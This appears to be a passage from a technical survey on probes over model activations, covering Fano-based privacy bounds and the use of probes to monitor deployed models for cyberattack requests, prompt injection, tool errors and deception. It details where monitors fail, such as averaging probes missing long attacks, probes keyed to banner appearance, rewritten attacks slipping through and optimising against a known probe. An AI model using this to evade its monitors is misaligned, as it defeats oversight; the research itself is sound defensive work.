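Noise that is not calibrated to a bound can fail to hide an attribute without anyone noticing. Tai added Gaussian noise to the LaBraM embeddings of sleep recordings. Heavy noise stopped an attacker from identifying the person, but a linear decoder could still tell sleep from waking in new people with 79.9% balanced accuracy at $\sigma=2$. A decoder that knew the noise level and gave less weight to the activations it affected most reached 81.7%. An attribute that shifts many activations slightly can survive the noise, because a decoder that adds them up averages out much of it.

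### From remaining uncertainty to accuracy

Some guarantees limit information instead of accuracy. Let $H=H(A\mid R)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a binary attribute after seeing the representation. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove that every adversary with no other information about the attribute has an error rate of at least $H/(2\log_2(6/H))$. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, state the same result as a limit on accuracy:

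$$\text{accuracy}\le1-\frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)}.$$

This bound is correct but weak. If the attribute is a fair coin toss independent of the representation, then $H=1$ and no decoder can achieve an expected accuracy above 50%, but the formula only limits accuracy to 81%.

The binary form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the right answer. Let $e(r)$ be the best decoder's probability of error at representation $r$, and let

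$$h(e)=-e\log_2e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

be the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. The uncertainty remaining at $r$ is $h(e(r))$. Because $h$ is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$H=\mathbb E\big[h(e(R))\big]\le h\big(\mathbb E[e(R)]\big).$$

The average error must therefore be at least the value between 0 and ½ at which $h$ equals $H$.

| Remaining uncertainty $H$ | Limit from the common formula | Limit from binary Fano |
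|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 bits | 81.0% | 55.9% |
| 0.9 bits | 83.6% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 bits | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| 0.1 bits | 99.2% | 98.7% |

The binary Fano inequality gives the best lower bound on error that can be computed from $H$ alone, because the bound is exact when the best decoder has the same probability of error for every person.

Both formulas require the true $H$. A failed probe's cross-entropy is not a substitute, because it includes a penalty for the probe's own mistakes and so can exceed $H$. For the vectors $(v,zv)$, the best linear probe has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Using that value as $H$ would wrongly imply that no decoder beats 50% accuracy, although the product of the coordinates reveals the attribute.

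Zhang and colleagues train a network to estimate how much information the representation contains about the attribute, while the encoder is trained to reduce that information. On CelebA, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 81% to 57%, and accuracy on the gray-hair detection task fell from 91% to 81%. The 57% is the accuracy of a trained classifier. The theorem would give a limit for all classifiers only if $H$ were known, and the network can only overestimate $H$.

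A reliable value of $H$ has to be derived from how the custodian made the representation. For vectors of length at most 1 with noise of $\sigma=8$, the standard formula for a Gaussian channel limits the information in the whole vector to 0.011 bits. For a balanced attribute, $H$ is then at least 0.989 bits, and the binary form of Fano's inequality limits accuracy to 56%, close to the 55% from the direct argument.

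### Comparing the routes

| Route | What must be true or known | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth best decoder | A small Barron constant, and the lowest training loss in the class | Any decoder's squared error | Millions of hidden units and billions of examples unless the constant is small |
| Few possible values | An independent sample with many people in every cell | Any decoder's balanced accuracy, with 95% confidence | Only a few bits about each person |
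| Known densities | An accurate density for each group, and each person's group at release | Any decoder's balanced accuracy | Under 2 points of task accuracy on census data, 16 on crime data |
| Noise scaled to the vectors' length | A limit on the length, and noise that stays secret | Any decoder's accuracy on every balanced attribute | The same limit on any balanced task about one person |
| Noise with a reconstruction bound | A differentiable encoder, and the attacker's prior knowledge | Average accuracy of reconstruction, but not of guessing an attribute | 0.4 to 35 points on CIFAR-10 |
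| Known remaining uncertainty | The true $H$, from the way the representation was made | Any decoder's accuracy | Whatever it takes to establish $H$ |

For a table of records and one or two planned tasks, restricting the representation to a few possible values is the best choice, because a custodian can check the assumptions and the loss of accuracy may be small. Relying on known densities preserves more detail, but it suits cases where someone else vouches for the densities, as Balunović and colleagues suggest a regulator could.

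None of these approaches yet gives a strong guarantee for a detailed embedding that must remain useful for many tasks about individual people. Scaled noise destroys too much information, a few hundred cells carry too little, and nobody can verify a density or a Barron constant in thousands of dimensions from a sample. A custodian with such an embedding can still make a claim about a bounded adversary, or release the answers to particular questions instead of the embedding.

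## Using probes to monitor a running model

Companies also use probes to monitor deployed models. A model computes its activations for every prompt anyway, so a probe can check them for signs of misuse, deception or error with little extra computation. If the probe's score reaches a chosen threshold, the company can block the request or pass it to a person or a stronger system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

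In monitoring, the bounded party is the defender rather than the adversary. A custodian hiding gender has to worry about decoders nobody has tried, because a recipient might use one. A company monitoring a model can rely only on the decoder it deployed, even if a better one could have caught an attack. If the probe doesn't flag an input, the company can claim only that this probe, with this training and threshold, found nothing. That claim is only as reliable as the tests of how often the probe misses similar inputs.

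Suppose a probe misses a share $m$ of attacks and flags a share $f$ of harmless prompts. Its silence multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack by

$$\frac{m}{1-f}.$$

If a probe misses 3% of the cases it should flag and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the absence of a flag cuts the odds of such a case 33-fold. If it misses 99%, the absence of a flag leaves the odds almost unchanged. Google's probes for Gemini came close to both cases.

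### Misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes meant to detect cyberattack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

The probes read one middle layer, which has a separate activation vector for every token. A prompt can have a million tokens, so each probe needs a way to combine the token scores:

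- The linear probe takes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages the sums over the whole prompt.
- A variant of the linear probe trains in the same way, but then uses the highest value of a running average.
- The attention probe passes each token through a small network and learns how much weight to give each token in the average.
- The rolling attention probe does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window.

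The training data contained no long prompts, except in one comparison. Each long test prompt contained a request surrounded by large amounts of code. The researchers trained 100 probes of each design from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
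|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 63.32% |
| Linear, running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 5.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 35.91% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 26.25% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 29.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 13.51% |

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 500 tokens, each scoring 10, and 900,000 tokens of code, each scoring −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. Using the highest token score instead avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt has many tokens that could score highly by accident. One design that used the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

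Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe did nearly as well without them. The researchers chose it for further tests because it clearly outperformed the older probe designs. They preferred it to a variant with a slightly lower overall error because the variant had much wider error bars. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that classifies prompts. Passing the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

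The selected probe missed 2.41% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks and 42.46% of a set of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. Kramár and colleagues conclude that detection in this domain is "a long way from adversarial robustness".

### Checking an AUC of 0.998

A probe can also score well by detecting the wrong thing. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads text and images. They planted an injection at one step of each task, in a banner on the screenshot, the page's underlying text or a tool's output. On 20 held-out tasks, a linear probe distinguished injected steps from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output.

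To find out what the probe had detected, the researchers first trained a classifier on four simple numbers, including how much longer each prompt was than its clean version. It reached an AUC of 1.000 on both kinds of text injection, because only injected prompts were longer. A high probe score on text injections therefore could not show that the probe recognised malicious content. The classifier reached only 0.614 on banners, which add almost no tokens to the prompt.

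For the banners, they kept the position, font and colour but changed the content, and scored the results with the original probe.

| Replacement banner | AUC, replacement against clean step | AUC, attack against replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe responded to scrambled text as strongly as to a real attack, so any similar-looking text in a banner is enough to produce the headline result. The 0.718 result is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it comes from five harmless instructions and has a 95% interval from 0.585 to 0.867.

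They also trained a probe on shuffled labels. It fitted the training data perfectly (AUC 1.000), as expected with 107,520 activations per step and only a few hundred training steps. On the real test labels it scored 0.492, close to chance, so memorised noise is an unlikely explanation for the 0.998. However, a probe that only detects banners would also pass this check. A probe trained on the two text injections scored 0.512 on banners, which gives no sign of a shared representation of malicious instructions.

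Li and colleagues would accept the claim that the probe distinguishes clean steps from this kind of attack on these data, but not the claim that it detects malicious content. They ask that future reports include a baseline that uses only simple metadata, direct comparisons with matched harmless banners, and confidence intervals that treat each task as a unit. They added these checks after seeing the 0.998 result. With 20 test tasks, an AUC near 0.5 does not prove that the probe ignores content.

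Other probes may depend less on appearance. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that probes trained on English agent tasks transferred strongly to a Chinese copy of those tasks, and vice versa. These probes are therefore unlikely to depend on particular English words, but they could still depend on the structure of the tasks, which the copy kept.

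### Tool errors under adversarial conditions

An agent can read an injection and still act correctly, so a probe that detects injections does not necessarily detect mistakes. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tests whether probes detect the mistakes. It uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and counts a step as wrong if the model's tool calls do not match the reference solution.

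The linear probes were trained only on ordinary runs, then tested on other tasks under ordinary conditions and three adversarial ones. The baselines were three measures of the model's uncertainty, including the average entropy of its predictions as it wrote the tool call. The table gives AUCs for the probe and for entropy.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B, probe / entropy | Qwen2.5-14B, probe / entropy | GLM-4.6V-Flash, probe / entropy |
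|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 | 0.699 / 0.718 |
| Prompt injection | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.676 / 0.723 |
| System override | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 | 0.621 / 0.711 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 | 0.711 / 0.733 |

Of 72 comparisons between a probe and an uncertainty measure, six remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All six favoured the uncertainty measure and involved Qwen2.5-14B under system override. The probe's AUC in that setting was 0.431, so it ranked a wrong call as less suspicious than a correct one more often than not.

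The adversarial conditions only partly explain why the probes did worse than entropy. Entropy was ahead even on ordinary runs, and prompt injection and tool poisoning barely changed the probes' scores. One reason may be that the probes read the last layer just before the model wrote its tool call, while entropy was computed from the call itself.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) instead read activations at the end of the call and tried many layers. Their probes reached AUCs above 0.80 on most of the 18 models they studied, with the best results in the middle to late layers. Many probes trained on some types of error also detected others, with AUCs above 0.75. These tests used simpler requests and no attacks, so they do not contradict the result for system override, but they suggest that Bhandari and Lingthep tested a weak version of the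 method.

### Why a probe misses something

A probe can fail because the signal lies outside its decoder class, as with the averaging linear probe. The running-average version shows that linear scores of individual tokens did contain a signal, but averaging them over the whole prompt obscured it. More training examples would not have helped much, because any average over a million tokens dilutes a short request, so the remedy is a different class of decoder.

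The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks when it was trained without long prompts, and 1.34% when it was trained with them. Its architecture was the same both times, so the decoder class was adequate and the high miss rate came from the gap in the training data.

Small differences from the training data can matter too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos shift the activations that probes read, even though the model still largely understands the user. But probes can remain useful when the data changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when a model mixes up facts from its prompt. In all six models tested, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on new vocabulary, new filler text and a new amount of interfering material.

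Detecting deception may require several probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single probe raised AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results.

A monitoring probe can fail because the model has no internal state that corresponds to what the probe is meant to detect. For example, a language model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates the two names. The same association can also lead it to a true statement, such as that Obama once lived in Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated errors caused by such associations from errors that depend little on the person or thing in question. In LLaMA-3-8B, probes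 distinguished the association errors from correct answers with AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the other errors. The paper concludes that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is true.

A sufficiently powerful decoder could still catch the Chicago error, because the activations identify the prompt. But it would have to encode Obama's birthplace, so it would be checking the fact instead of detecting whether the model represents its answer as wrong. A company could check the fact from the text alone.

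In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the possibility that a model's deceptive answers have no common internal cause, just as a chess program may often play a certain tactic without any internal feature for it, because it runs a new search for each move. The authors see a more immediate obstacle, which is that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception rather than role-play or a learned reflex. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a probe misses strategic deception.

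Retraining the same probe on the missed cases tests whether the training data caused the misses, and training a stronger probe on the original data tests whether the decoder class was too limited. If both probes still miss these cases, it is more plausible that the model lacks the internal state, but a signal could still be present and too hard to find, as it would be if it were encrypted. Optimising a model or an input against a known probe can also make it fail.

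### What a fair report contains

A report on a probe should give the threshold and both error rates, because a probe with a high AUC can still detect poorly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

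A probe's error rates also apply only to the version of the model on which they were measured. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed while the model was updated. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, so it stays the same if an update raises every score equally, even if many harmless prompts then cross the threshold. After an update, a company should measure the false-alarm rate again on stored harmless prompts and reset the threshold if necessary. This requires no new labels.

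Comparing a probe with signals that are easier to obtain shows whether the activations add anything. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined information from a model's output into a strong baseline. Adding activations raised its AUC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another. The gain can be larger when a model is deliberately concealing something. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reports in *SynthDeception* (2026) that probes can detect deception and sabotage in test environments better than monitors that have access only to a model's actions.

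The report should also describe the training data and the test inputs, define what a positive label means, and include harmless examples that resemble the attacks. It should say whether anyone tried to evade the probe. For the selected Gemini probe, a fair statement might read:

The probe reads one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and was trained without long prompts. On long prompts containing code, it missed 3.03% of cyberattack requests and flagged 1.23% of ordinary requests. When asked to classify those prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself missed 6.06% of the cyberattack requests and flagged 0.7% of the ordinary ones. The probe missed 42.46% of short attacks that another model had rewritten.

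If the statement also included the threshold and the sizes of the test sets, a reader could judge what it means when the probe does not flag a similar prompt. The statement would not cover a later version of Gemini or requests about biological weapons.
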